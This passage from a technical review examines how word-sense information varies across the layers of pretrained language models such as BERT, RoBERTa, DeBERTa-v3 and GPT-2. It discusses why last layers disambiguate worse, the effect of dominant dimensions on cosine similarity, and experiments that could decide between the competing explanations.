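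A layer's score on words with good examples does not guarantee that it will work in a system that has to fill gaps. The validation set should contain the same kinds of gaps as the final task. If that isn't possible, a weighted sum is a safer choice than a single layer, because a weakness in one layer has less effect on the result. One layer can still influence the sum substantially, since XLNet-large's layer 8 receives about 30% of the weight at t = 0.005. For the original BERT-large, the choice hardly matters in disambiguation, because layer 23, the sum of the last four layers and the weighted sum all score between 73.9 and 74.2.

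### Selecting dimensions within each layer

All these methods use a layer's whole vector. In *Breaking Down Word Semantics from Pre-trained Language Models through Layer-wise Dimension Selection*, Choi (2023) instead used only 128 of the 768 entries in each layer of cased BERT-base to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Choi selected these entries by training a mask of ones and zeros, without changing BERT's own weights.

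The training used groups of three occurrences of a word. If z₀ and z₁ are masked vectors with the same sense, and z₂ has a different one, the loss is:

L = max(cos(z₀, z₂) − cos(z₀, z₁), 0)

The loss is zero once the pair with the same sense is at least as similar as the pair with different senses. The program then computes a separate cosine for each of the 12 layers, and a small classifier combines the 12 numbers into a yes-or-no answer. A weighted sum of vectors would instead give a single cosine for all the layers.

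| Test | Sum of the last four | Separate cosine for each layer | Separate cosines with mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ambiguous nouns | 74.3 | 76.8 | 80.2 |
| SemCor | 75.8 | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| Word-in-Context | 65.1 | 66.7 | – |

Word-in-Context has no sense labels for training a mask. On the other two tests, the mask improved the results while discarding five sixths of each vector. Coenen and colleagues similarly found that a trained projection to 128 dimensions preserves BERT's WSD score. The larger gain was on a test with only 20 words, and the mask's training data included the same words in other sentences. Some of the entries the mask keeps may therefore suit those words rather than word senses in general.

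The classifier learned these weights for the cosines of the masked vectors:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −2.9 | −0.7 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 2.6 | −3.7 | −1.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 5.2 |

Choi reads the classifier's weights as a sign that it rejects layers 1, 2, 7 and 8 and relies most on the last layer. But the cosines of different layers probably rise and fall together, so their weights are hard to interpret one by one. Suppose the cosine at layer 12 reflects both the sense and the word's position, while the cosine at layer 1 reflects only the position. Subtracting the layer-1 cosine would then leave a better measure of the sense, so layer 1 would be useful despite its negative weight. For the same reason, the high weight of layer 12 doesn't show that it would be the best layer by itself.

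The benefit may also be specific to the cased model. Choi found that the mask only marginally improved uncased BERT-base, which scored higher to begin with.

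## Does the training task explain the fall at the last layer?

A common explanation for the weak last layer is that masked language modeling (MLM) adapts it to predicting words, which blurs the differences between their senses. This may partly explain the fall in BERT, but no published study seems to have tested every step of the explanation. It can't fully explain the fall in other models, because the largest fall occurs in DeBERTa-v3, which learns to detect replaced words instead of predicting hidden ones. The broader idea that the last layer adapts to whatever task the model learns fits more of the results but is harder to disprove.

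### From predicting a word to confusing its senses

The explanation is a chain of four steps, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The last layer's vectors have to predict a word form, such as "mouse", whatever its sense | True by design, because MLM's predictions come from this layer |
| The vectors of all occurrences of "mouse" move back together near the top | Voita and colleagues found this in a six-layer network, but tests on BERT have not clearly shown it |
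| The differences between the animal and the device shrink | Weak and mixed |
| The nearest-centroid classifier makes more errors | The two main layer sweeps found this |

The training task does not easily explain why accuracy falls so late. The network of Voita and colleagues rebuilds word forms over the top two of its six layers. If BERT-large also rebuilt them gradually, we would expect its sense accuracy to fall earlier than it does, but accuracy climbs until layer 23 and drops only at layer 24.

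Mickus and colleagues found evidence against a strong return to word forms. They ran text from the Gutenberg collection of books through uncased BERT-large and averaged the last-layer vectors of each word piece. For 25.9% of the occurrences, the vector was closer to the average of some other word piece than to the average of its own. That share is high for a layer thought to group vectors by word. But they measured only the last layer, so the share could be even higher in the layer below.

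The argument also has a gap, because drawing vectors together doesn't by itself cause errors. In the earlier example, "mouse" had the centroids (4, 1) for the animal and (1, 4) for the device, and a new occurrence had the vector (3, 2). Suppose the next layer moves all three halfway towards (2.5, 2.5), the midpoint of the two centroids. They become (3.25, 1.75), (1.75, 3.25) and (2.75, 2.25). The new occurrence's cosines with the animal and device centroids change from 0.94 and 0.74 to 0.98 and 0.92. The difference falls from 0.20 to 0.06, but the classifier still picks the animal.

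Errors become more common only if the differences between senses shrink more than the differences within a sense. That could happen if the last layer removed information about meaning but kept the variation due to position and wording.

### "Square" and the cluster scores

Loureiro and colleagues looked for signs of the effect in two small experiments. In the first, they compared ALBERT-XXL's vector for "square" in the sentence "The square was absolutely crowded" with the centroids of the word's three senses in SemCor: a shape, a public square and a mathematical operation. The pattern of similarities at the last layers was closer to the pattern at the first layers than to the one at the middle layers, where the correct sense stood out most clearly.

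They present this, in a single sentence, as possible support for the account by Voita and colleagues. But the resemblance may mean little, because any two layers that separate the senses poorly, for whatever reason, will give three similar cosines. At the first layers, the cosines also depend on which forms of the word appear with each sense in SemCor.

The second experiment used silhouette scores. For one occurrence of a word, the score is:

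s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the average distance to other occurrences with the same sense, and b is the average distance to occurrences of the nearest other sense. The score is close to 1 for tight, well-separated senses and about 0 for overlapping ones. It suits this question because it doesn't change when all distances shrink by the same factor. If a falls from 0.40 to 0.20 and b from 0.60 to 0.30, the score stays at 0.33.

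Loureiro and colleagues averaged the scores over 20 ambiguous words, with ten sentences for each sense:

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.156 | 0.384 | 0.369 |
| ALBERT-XXL | 0.137 | 0.328 | 0.273 |
| XLNet-large | 0.064 | 0.167 | 0.049 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.210 |

RoBERTa-large doesn't fit the explanation. Its senses form clearer clusters at the last layer than in the middle layers, although its nearest-centroid accuracy is lower at the last layer. RoBERTa trains only on MLM, so any blurring caused by word prediction should be easy to see.

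BERT-large barely fits this explanation. The difference between its middle and last layers is only 0.015, and on restricted MASC the last layer is slightly more accurate than layer 12 (72 against 71). The comparison also leaves out layer 23, which has the best accuracy, so it can't show whether the clusters get worse between that layer and the last. Loureiro and colleagues call the cause of the variation between layers "elusive". They ask for controlled experiments, but say these may be too expensive for models of this size.

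Other researchers have used the same explanation for different tasks. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) found a U-shaped curve when clustering whole sentences with BERT, with the first and last layers giving good results. It attributes the last layer's usefulness to recreated token identity. On most classification tasks, however, results rose through the layers and then fell, and layer 10 was best on average. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) trained classifiers on a Dutch BERT and on multilingual BERT. The weights these classifiers learned for the layers peaked between layers 5 and 9 and then declined. A return to token identity could produce all these curves, but so could other changes in the last layer.

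### Models that learn other tasks

A better test is to look at ELECTRA and DeBERTa-v3, which don't have to predict the word at each position. These are the changes in F1 from layer 11 to layer 12 in the sweep by Teglia and colleagues, for senses with at least five examples:

| Model | Training task | SemCor | Oxford dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base cased | MLM and passage pairs | −1.56 | −0.56 |
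| BERT-base uncased | MLM and passage pairs | −1.18 | −0.08 |
| RoBERTa-base | MLM | −3.51 | −1.15 |
| ELECTRA-base | Detecting replaced words | −2.20 | −2.23 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | Detecting replaced words | −12.85 | −11.26 |

The last two models both fall more than BERT with either dictionary, though they should not fall at all if rebuilding word forms were the only cause.

In DeBERTa-v3, the vectors of a word become more similar towards the last layer, even though the model wasn't trained on the task that supposedly causes this. On SemCor, the average cosine between occurrences of the same sense rises from 0.54 at layer 10 to 0.82 at layer 12, and the average between different senses of a word rises from 0.44 to 0.79. But without figures for random words, we can't tell whether this happens to each word separately or to all vectors at once.

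The convergence doesn't account for the errors either. If we turn the cosines into distances by subtracting them from 1, the within-sense distance is 75% of the between-sense distance at layer 7, 84% at layer 11 and 85% at layer 12. The ratio hardly changes between layers 11 and 12, but accuracy falls by almost 13 points. The fall must come from something these averages don't capture, perhaps something that affects some words much more than others.

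*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* measures the influence of word form more directly. It compares the activations of pairs of words inside the feed-forward step and computes:

R = (P − Y) / (M − C)

P is the average similarity between activations for the same word in different senses, Y for different words with the same sense, M for the same word in the same sense, and C for different words with different senses. At R = 0, sharing a word form makes the activations as similar as sharing a meaning does. At R = 1, word form accounts for all the similarity.

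R generally declines with depth in both BERT and ELECTRA, and more steeply than in left-to-right models. If BERT's last layers returned to word forms, R should rise there, though a general decline could hide a small rise. These activations also differ from the contextual vectors used in the centroid tests, because the layer still has to transform them and add the vector from below.

The results for XLNet, which predicts words in varying orders, are harder to interpret. On the standard test set, the base version gains 1.7 points from the second-to-last layer to the last, while the large version loses 4.2. Since both learn the same task, the task alone can't determine the direction of the change. Inferred centroids may distort these scores, but the large version also drops sharply at the end on restricted MASC.

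In training, XLNet makes its predictions from a set of vectors that exclude the word at their own position. The last-layer vectors that researchers extract come from a different set, which training never uses directly for a prediction. A poor last layer in XLNet is therefore weak evidence about the effects of predicting words.

Whole-word masking changes which word pieces BERT has to predict together, but BERT still has to predict a specific piece at each masked position. If the explanation is right, the score should therefore fall at the last layer here too, and it does. On the standard test set, the drop from the next-to-last layer to the last is 1.4 points in cased BERT-large with whole-word masking and 0.6 without it. In the uncased versions, the drops are 1.0 and 0.2. Both differences are 0.8 points, or about 58 test words, and each comes from comparing just two training runs. This is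 too little evidence to conclude that whole-word masking makes the fall worse.

Left-to-right models use the top vector to predict the next word, not the current one. Scott and colleagues nevertheless found that two meanings of a word move closer together in the late layers. In Qwen 2.5, this trend reverses at the last layer, where the typical distance is 0.50, compared with 0.42 across the late layers. They suggest that this jump may come from preparing the output. The last layer can apparently depart from the trend in either direction.

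### A broader version of the explanation

DeBERTa-v3's fall at the last layer is evidence that rebuilding word forms doesn't cause every such fall. Rebuilding word forms could still cause the fall in BERT, because the two models' falls may have different causes.

More generally, the last layer may adapt to whatever output the training requires, so that differences that don't affect this output become less prominent. A model trained to detect replaced words has to separate originals from replacements. Almost every word in ordinary text is an original, so the vectors may all share a large component. This would fit the high cosines in DeBERTa-v3's last layer, both within and between senses.

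This version of the explanation can fit almost any result unless it also predicts when there will be no fall at the last layer. The obvious case is a training task that depends on word senses, such as translation, where a system has to choose between "Bank" and "Ufer" when translating "bank" into German. *Encoders Help You Disambiguate Word Senses in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) found that in Transformer encoders trained to translate, disambiguation accuracy rises consistently up to the top layer.

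This is the best support for the broader version, but the results are hard to compare directly with BERT's for two reasons. The study used trained classifiers, which can recover information that a cosine test would miss because of how the vectors are arranged. The top of a translation encoder also feeds a second network, so it is not the last stage before the output.

Another way to test the idea is to train an existing model further and see whether its best layer moves. *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (2026) grouped occurrences of words by sense without a predefined list of senses. With one clustering method, the best layer was 20 in uncased BERT-large and 23 in a version trained further on Wiktionary, a shift in the expected direction. But the best layer was 11 in BERT-base and 9 in MirrorWiC, a version trained further on words in context. With a second clustering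 method, X-means, neither kind of further training moved the overall best layer, which was 21 for both large models and 12 for both base models.

### The passage task, width and depth

BERT's second training task, on pairs of passages, is another possible cause of the fall. Because of this task, BERT's input marks each word with a segment vector, and residual connections carry part of that vector to the last layer. Mickus and colleagues found that, at the last layer, a word's vectors in first sentences were closer to their own average than to the average for second sentences, and vice versa. This effect was stronger than the tendency of vectors to group by word (0.53 against 0.12 standard deviations).

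The mark can make BERT's vectors match human ratings much less closely. Mickus and colleagues added up the vectors in each sentence and compared the similarity of the sums with human ratings of the sentences. The correlation was 0.48 when BERT read the sentences separately and 0.36 when it read them as a pair. On a second set of ratings, it fell from 0.59 to 0.37.

However, this doesn't explain the fall in sense accuracy well. When BERT reads one sentence at a time, every word gets the same mark, so the mark can't make BERT represent two occurrences of "mouse" differently. Mickus and colleagues make this point about single inputs, and they examined only the last layer, so their results can't show a change from the layer below. Accuracy can also fall without the passage task, since RoBERTa wasn't trained on it and its accuracy falls more than BERT's. The task may still affect BERT's last layer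 in some other way, as Brunner and colleagues suspected.

The size of the model is another candidate. The four ALBERT models learn the same tasks from the same amount of text but differ in width and depth. These are their changes from the second-to-last to the last layer on the standard test set:

| Model | Layers | Entries per vector | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base | 12 | 768 | +1.0 |
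| ALBERT-large | 24 | 1,024 | −0.4 |
| ALBERT-XL | 24 | 2,048 | −4.7 |
| ALBERT-XXL | 12 | 4,096 | −4.3 |

The two widest models fall by similar amounts although one has twice as many layers, so depth seems to matter little. Width correlates better with the falls, but the comparison covers only four training runs, tested partly on inferred centroids. Wide models may be more prone to a fall, but width isn't necessary for one, since DeBERTa-v3-base falls by 13 points with only 768 entries per vector.

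ALBERT is also a problem for any explanation in which training adapts the last layer's own weights, because all its layers share the same weights. On restricted MASC, ALBERT-XL stays at 69 from layer 17 to layer 23 and then drops to 64 at the last layer. Since the last layer applies the same weights as the layers before it, whatever causes the drop must already be present in the vectors that reach it.

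### Differences between training runs

Two models with the same design, task and text can still differ, because training starts from random weights and presents the text in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices.

Chance is unlikely to explain the fall in general. On the standard test set, the last layer was worse than the one below it in 11 models, better in two and equal in one. If rises and falls were equally likely and each model behaved independently, 11 or more of the 13 models that changed would fall about 1% of the time. The true figure is somewhat higher, because models from one family tend to behave alike. Chance is a much better explanation for oddities in a single model, such as the peak at layer 17 in uncased BERT-large with whole-word masking.

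No one appears to have published a layer-by-layer test of word-sense information in BERT models retrained from several seeds, but the available comparisons suggest that one would be worthwhile. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023) retrained BERT 25 times with different seeds and used a trained transformation to align the models' vectors as closely as possible. The remaining distance between models was about 0.02 in layers 1 to 6 and grew to more than 0.06 in layers 7 to 12. The upper layers, where the sense scores peak and fall, therefore vary most between runs.

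*The MultiBERTs* (2021), which released retrained BERT models, shows that the seed can affect a practical result. The paper used these models to build systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to, and measured how strongly the systems' gender bias correlated with real differences between occupations. The correlation was 0.45 ± 0.11 across seeds. The spread would have been about 0.05 if BERT's seed had made no difference. Two seeds differed by 0.20, which is too much to be explained by the training of the pronoun systems.

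### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would train models that differ only in their task. All of them would have BERT-base's 12 layers and 768-dimensional vectors, and would learn from the same text for the same number of steps. The competing explanations make different predictions about the last layer:

| Training task | If word prediction is the cause | If any task can be the cause | If the passage task is the cause |
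|---|---|---|---|
| MLM alone | Fall | Fall | No fall |
| MLM and passage pairs | Fall | Fall | Fall |
| Detecting replaced words | No fall | Fall | No fall |
| Predicting the hidden word's synset | No fall | No fall | No fall |

In the last task, the model would have to tell the animal from the device but wouldn't have to name the word, because a synset can contain several words. An automatic system would have to label the training text, and its errors would add some noise.

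Each task's model would need to be trained with several random seeds. If the size of the fall varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, five runs per task would give the difference between two tasks a standard error of √(1/5 + 1/5), or 0.63 points. A difference of 2 points would then be more than three standard errors. At every layer, one would measure accuracy on restricted MASC, the distances within and between senses, and how closely the occurrences of a word group together compared with random words. For the original explanation to hold, every step in it would have to appear at the same layer in the MLM models. Repeating the experiment with wider vectors would test the pattern seen in ALBERT.

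Another experiment would need less compute because it starts from a pretrained BERT-base. Researchers would remove layer 12 and continue MLM training with predictions made from layer 11. If being next to the output causes the fall, layer 11 should get worse at separating senses and the peak should move to a lower layer. The control would be the complete model, trained further for the same length of time. Testing whether the effect is specific to word prediction would require repeating the experiment with another training task.

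Existing models could provide some evidence. *Subspace Chronicles* (2023) describes 145 saved stages of BERT's training from the MultiBERTs project, covering five seeds and 2 million training steps, and adds its own for the first 20,000 steps. A layer sweep on these would show how much the fall varies between seeds, and whether it appears as the model gets better at predicting words. A fall that appeared before the model had learned to predict words would be strong evidence against the original explanation.

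## Is sense information lost, or only harder to read by cosine?

A layer may disambiguate poorly because its vectors no longer hold the difference between two senses, or because they hold it in a form that barely affects cosine similarity. In several models, one to three dimensions outweigh all the others in the cosine, and correcting for them makes the late layers score much higher on word-similarity tests. But this doesn't easily explain BERT's weak last layer. In BERT-base, a single dimension dominates the cosine most at layer 11, where disambiguation is at or near its most accurate, and less at layer 12, where accuracy usually falls.

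### What a cosine test can miss

A vector contains the information that distinguishes two senses if some rule can recover the sense from it. A good score from the nearest-centroid classifier shows that the information is present, but the classifier applies only one rule, so it can score poorly even when another rule would recover the sense.

Suppose "mouse" has the vector (10, 1) in a sentence about the animal and (10, −1) in one about the device. Their cosine is 0.98, but the sign of the second number still separates them. A layer where the two senses have a cosine of 0.98 may therefore preserve the distinction as well as a layer where their cosine is 0.50. The distinction would be lost if both vectors were (10, 0), because they would be identical, with a cosine of 1.00, and no rule could tell them apart.

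The right centroid can still be closer when cosines are high, so a high cosine doesn't by itself cause errors. Errors arise when the large number varies between sentences for reasons unrelated to sense, because that variation can outweigh the small number.

Brunner and colleagues found the same gap for token identity. Their trained map still worked well in BERT's upper layers, where their untrained lookup failed more and more often.

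### Dimensions that dominate the cosine

A cosine is a sum with one term for each dimension i:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured each dimension's average contribution to cosine similarity over 500,000 random pairs of word pieces from Wikipedia, using 12-layer versions of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. If all 768 dimensions contributed equally, each would supply about 0.13% of the average cosine. In the upper layers of these models, between one and three "rogue dimensions" supplied most of it. In XLNet's last layer, one dimension has an average value of 180, while the others average about −0.08.

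A large but constant dimension would raise every cosine without changing which pairs are most similar. To check for this, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the largest dimension, recalculated the cosines, and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained. These are the results for BERT:

| Layer | Average cosine of random pairs | Share from the largest dimension | Variation explained without it |
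|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 54% | 89% |
| 4 | 0.28 | 78% | 46% |
| 8 | 0.33 | 67% | 40% |
| 10 | 0.40 | 82% | 12% |
| 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 5% |
| 12 | 0.37 | 69% | 21% |

At layer 11, a single dimension almost entirely determines which random pairs look similar. The same dimension accounts for most of the strong anisotropy that Ethayarajh found there.

Layer 11 does surprisingly well in the centroid tests, probably because disambiguation compares a word only with its own senses. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the dominant dimensions react strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. A dimension that mainly separates full stops from other tokens has a large effect on random pairs, but it adds nearly the same amount to the cosines of "mouse" with its animal and device centroids.

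The dominant dimension of BERT-base seems to come from how the model marks position. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, found that dimension 557 has the lowest value in 96.6% of the model's vectors. This dimension also stands out in the embedding for the first position, and the rescaling step in each layer helps to preserve it. When they trained a small RoBERTa without position embeddings, no such dimension appeared, but that model predicted words so poorly that it may differ from a normal one in many other ways.

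A dimension can dominate the cosine without having much effect on the model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set one dimension at a time to zero and measured how much the predicted words changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the dimensions that dominate the cosine had very little effect. In BERT, the mismatch between a dimension's influence on the cosine and its effect on predictions was smaller, so its dominant dimension is not simply noise.

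### Standardising each dimension

The simplest correction puts all dimensions on the same scale. For each layer, one computes the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of every dimension over a large sample of text, then replaces each value xᵢ with:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

The correction gives every dimension a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It needs no sense labels, unlike the projection that Coenen and colleagues trained.

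Suppose a layer has three dimensions. The first is large and depends on position, the second depends on sense, and the third is the same for every use of "mouse". Over all words, the dimensions have means of (8, 0, 4) and standard deviations of (4, 0.5, 1). The animal centroid is (12, 1, 5), the device centroid is (4, −1, 5), and a new use of "mouse" for the animal has the vector (4, 1, 5).

| Vectors | Cosine with animal | Cosine with device | Choice |
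|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.88 | 0.95 | Device |
| Mean subtracted | −0.78 | 0.89 | Device |
| Standardised | 0.67 | −0.33 | Animal |

Subtracting the mean isn't enough here, because the first dimension still varies much more than the second. Timkey and van Schijndel found the same problem in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where subtracting the mean helped little.

Standardisation can also do harm, because it gives an uninformative dimension as much weight as a useful one. This may amplify small, irrelevant differences that previously had little effect on cosine similarity.

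Other corrections remove the directions in which the vectors vary most, or replace each value with its rank within the vector. Whitening standardises the dimensions and also removes correlations between them. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) whitened vectors from seven models before testing them for social bias. Whitening reduced the average cosine of random pairs in GPT-2 from 0.997 to almost zero. This shows that it removes anisotropy, but not that it makes word senses easier to distinguish.

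### How the correction changes layer curves

Timkey and van Schijndel tested standardisation on four lists of human ratings of word similarity and relatedness, with 4,577 word pairs in all. For each word, they averaged its vectors from 200 to 500 sentences. Without standardisation, the fit to the ratings dropped towards the top of the models, but with it the late layers did as well as the middle ones or better. Standardisation helped at almost every layer of every model, and the main exceptions were the early layers of BERT.

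The upper layers may therefore have scored low in the similarity tests of Vulić and colleagues partly because some dimensions dominate cosine similarity and because each word had only one vector.

Timkey and van Schijndel also repeated Ethayarajh's measurements of context-specificity after removing the five largest dimensions. The average cosine between random words was then at most 0.25 in every layer of every model. Occurrences of the same word were clearly more alike than random words in every layer, including the last layer of GPT-2, where Ethayarajh had found almost no difference. Some of the apparent growth in context-specificity therefore came from a few dimensions.

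These results concern whole words, so a better fit to similarity ratings doesn't show that a layer separates a word's senses any better.

### No corrected sweep for disambiguation

Nobody seems to have published a layer sweep for WSD with standardised vectors. The closest experiment is by Luo and colleagues, who set the dominant dimensions to zero and used the Word-in-Context test. They counted a pair of sentences as having the same meaning if its cosine exceeded a threshold, and report the best layer and threshold for each model:

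| Model | Best layer before | Accuracy | Best layer after | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 7 | 67.5 | 10 | 68.4 |
| BERT-large | 12 | 70.2 | 12 | 70.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 10 | 69.0 | 11 | 69.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 10 | 70.4 | 16 | 71.3 |

The best layer moves up in three of the four models, as we would expect if dominant dimensions had been obscuring information in the upper layers. But the gains are small. BERT-base gains 0.9 points, or about 49 of the 5,428 sentence pairs.

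The choice of thresholds may account for part of the gain. Luo and colleagues tried only nine, from 0.1 to 0.9. Before the correction, most of RoBERTa's cosines were high, so only a few of these thresholds were useful. The correction spread the cosines out, so the same nine thresholds could divide them more finely. A nearest-centroid classifier has no threshold, so it might gain less from the correction.

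Bihani and Rayz (2021), in *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)*, measured the average cosine between same-sense occurrences and between different-sense occurrences at every layer, subtracting the average cosine of random words from each. In BERT, the gap between the two averages was largest at layer 6 (0.12), then shrank to 0.07 at layer 11 and was 0.09 at layer 12. They concluded that the upper layers lose sense information. But subtracting the same baseline from both averages doesn't change the gap between them, so the gap isn't corrected for anisotropy. The gap is also a poor guide to accuracy, because among the upper layers it is smallest at layer 11, where the centroid classifier does especially well.

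Two findings give reason to doubt that standardisation would remove the fall at BERT's last layer. In BERT-base, the largest dimension has less influence at layer 12 than at layer 11. In BERT-large, Luo and colleagues found dominant dimensions in layers 1 to 23 but none in layer 24. If dominant dimensions caused the fall, they should be strongest in the last layer. Sense information could still be hidden there in another way, such as behind many moderately large dimensions, and standardisation might then help.

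Trained classifiers give better evidence that sense information survives in the last layer. Hadiwinoto and colleagues' classifier did about as well with BERT's last layer alone as with all the layers. If the last layer had lost much that the others still held, using all the layers should have improved the results.

A corrected sweep would take little compute. One would compute the means and standard deviations for each layer on unlabelled text, use them to standardise the SemCor and MASC vectors, and repeat the test on the same words. If layer 24 of BERT-large caught up with layer 23, its weakness would lie in how the information is arranged. If it didn't, a classifier trained on each layer separately could help show whether the information is missing or still there but hard to read by cosine.

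### Similar vectors, different predictions

Scott and colleagues compared cosines with what a model does next in three left-to-right models: GPT-2 small (12 layers), Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) and Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers). They tested each model on 156 to 167 sentence pairs that use a word in unrelated senses, such as the two kinds of "bank", and 86 to 94 pairs that use a word in related senses, such as the two kinds of "mouse". A language model drafted most of the sentences, and the researchers edited them.

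At every layer, they measured the cosine distance between the word's two vectors. They also converted each vector into a prediction of the next word, using the matrix that the model normally applies only at the end. This technique, called the logit lens, gives a score for every word in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence then measures how far the two predictions P and Q differ:

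D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(w) log(P(w) / Q(w))

It is 0 for identical predictions and has no upper limit.

In all three models, the cosine distance peaked in the middle layers and fell in the late ones, but the difference in predictions kept growing. For unrelated meanings in GPT-2, the average KL divergence rose from 2.1 in the early layers to 10.7 in the middle and 16.5 in the late ones. In Llama and Qwen, some values were too extreme to average, so Scott and colleagues ranked them on a scale from 0 to 1. The typical rank rose from 0.14 to 0.46 and 0.82 in Llama, and from 0.14 to 0.53 and 0.89 in Qwen. The pattern was nearly the same for related meanings.

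The two measures can disagree partly because cosine ignores vector length, while predictions depend on it. Suppose a model scores only two words, giving (1, 0) in one sentence and (0, 1) in the other. The KL divergence between the predictions is 0.46. If the scores are (10, 0) and (0, 10), it is 10, although the cosine distance is 1 in both cases. Vectors in models of this kind usually grow longer with depth. Models normally rescale them before the final prediction, but the paper doesn't mention doing so for the logit lens. Without rescaling, some of the rise in KL divergence would come from longer vectors rather than a clearer distinction between meanings.

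GPT-2 offers another clue that does not depend on length. The cosine distance between the two sets of word scores kept rising into the late layers (from 0.10 to 0.29 to 0.41 for related meanings), even though the distance between the vectors themselves fell. The scores are the vector multiplied by a fixed matrix, so reweighting the vector was enough to make the difference visible again. In Llama and Qwen, the distance between the scores also fell in the late layers, though less sharply in Qwen.

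Some of the sentence pairs differ only after the target word, which is a problem for left-to-right models. In these models, a word's vector doesn't depend on the words after it, so "pen" has exactly the same vector at every layer in "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs". Such pairs lower the average distances, but they can't produce the peak in the middle layers.

### Swapping one sentence's vector into another

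A difference between two vectors might not affect the model's output. To test this, Scott and colleagues replaced an ambiguous word's vector at one layer with the same word's vector from the other sentence, then ran the remaining layers as usual. If the new prediction resembles the one for the sentence the vector came from, the vector contains information that affects the output.

For this test, the word had to be at the same position in both sentences, which left 66 to 86 pairs with unrelated meanings. The table shows what share of the ten most likely next words matched those of the sentence that supplied the vector:

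| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.34 | 0.77–0.79 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28–0.34 | 0.73–0.78 | 0.95–0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.23–0.24 | 0.66–0.69 | 0.95 |

The early figures mean little, because the selected pairs could already share up to 40% of their top predictions. For the 25 to 36 pairs per model with related meanings, the late layers reached 0.93 to 0.97.

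Scott and colleagues conclude that late vectors still determine the output although they look more alike. This is true, but the models' design almost guarantees it. A left-to-right model predicts the next word from the last vector at the current position, so inserting a vector just below the top also transfers its prediction. The result does show that the closer vectors keep at least some of what distinguishes the two sentences. The results from the middle layers are more informative, because a vector inserted there shifts most of the top predictions even though many layers still have to process it.

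The test also doesn't isolate word sense. One pair is "That factory can produce many cars" and "We buy fresh produce at the market". The next word differs partly because "produce" is a verb in the first sentence and a noun in the second, so the inserted vector may transfer grammar as well as meaning.

In a third experiment, Scott and colleagues set the vectors at one layer to zero and measured the effect on later layers. In GPT-2 and Qwen, zeroing an early layer removed nearly all of the difference between the two meanings, both in cosine distance and in the predictions. In Llama, the cosine distance fell by at most about 14%, but the difference between the predictions fell by 95% to 100%. They found no clear explanation in the models' designs. Zeroed vectors never occur in normal use, so this is weak evidence about how the models handle meaning, but the Llama result is another case where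 cosine and predictions disagree.

### How far this applies to BERT

A higher cosine between two senses doesn't show that a layer has lost the distinction, in BERT or any other model. The evidence that the distinction survives in the last layer is harder to apply to BERT, because BERT's last layer has a different function.

A left-to-right model predicts the next word from its last vector for "mouse", so keeping the two meanings apart in that vector can improve the prediction. BERT's last vector for "mouse" is only used to predict "mouse" itself, which is the same word in either sense. No later layer reads this vector, so BERT could drop the sense at layer 12 without making its word predictions worse. At layer 11 the sense can still be useful, because layer 12 can use it to predict other words. This would fit a drop in sense information that comes only at the last layer, but it doesn't show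 that BERT actually discards the sense there.

Unlike left-to-right models such as Llama and Qwen, BERT also reads the words after "mouse". A curve from one of those models may partly reflect how much the earlier words reveal about the sense, so its peak can't be used to predict where BERT's should be. Scott and colleagues leave open whether their pattern extends to models like BERT.

### Tracing a sense through learning

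Rozner and Shain tested models closer to BERT without comparing vectors. They briefly trained a model on one altered sentence, then checked which other sentences the change affected. For example, they taught it to prefer the meaningless word "glam" to "duck" in "A duck quacks". If the model treats the animal and the food as different, the probability of "glam" should rise more in other sentences about the animal than in sentences about eating duck.

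Training takes only a few steps, generally between one and five, and lowers the loss:

L = log p(duck | context) − log p(glam | context)

The effect on another sentence is the change in the log odds of "glam" against "duck":

R = log [p′(glam) / p′(duck)] − log [p(glam) / p(duck)]

Here p is the probability before training and p′ is the probability after it. A large R means that what the model learned from the first sentence carried over to the second.

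They applied this to 20 ambiguous nouns, each with 100 sentences divided equally among its senses. The score is the chance that a pair of sentences using the noun in the same sense shows a stronger link than a pair using it in different senses, so guessing would score 0.5. For comparison, they also scored the cosines between the noun's vectors at the best layer and at the last layer.

| Model | Effect of learning | Cosine, best layer | Cosine, last layer |
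|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-base | 0.829 | 0.755 | 0.738 |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.871 | 0.801 | 0.769 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.811 | 0.798 | 0.759 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.845 | 0.889 | 0.816 |
| GPT-BERT | 0.692 | 0.713 | 0.693 |

The learning method beat the best single layer in three of the five models, even though Rozner and Shain chose that layer by its score on the same test. It beat the last layer in four models and nearly tied with it in GPT-BERT, which was trained on far less text. Untrained versions of the models scored between 0.50 and 0.56, so the method finds little structure in models that should have none.

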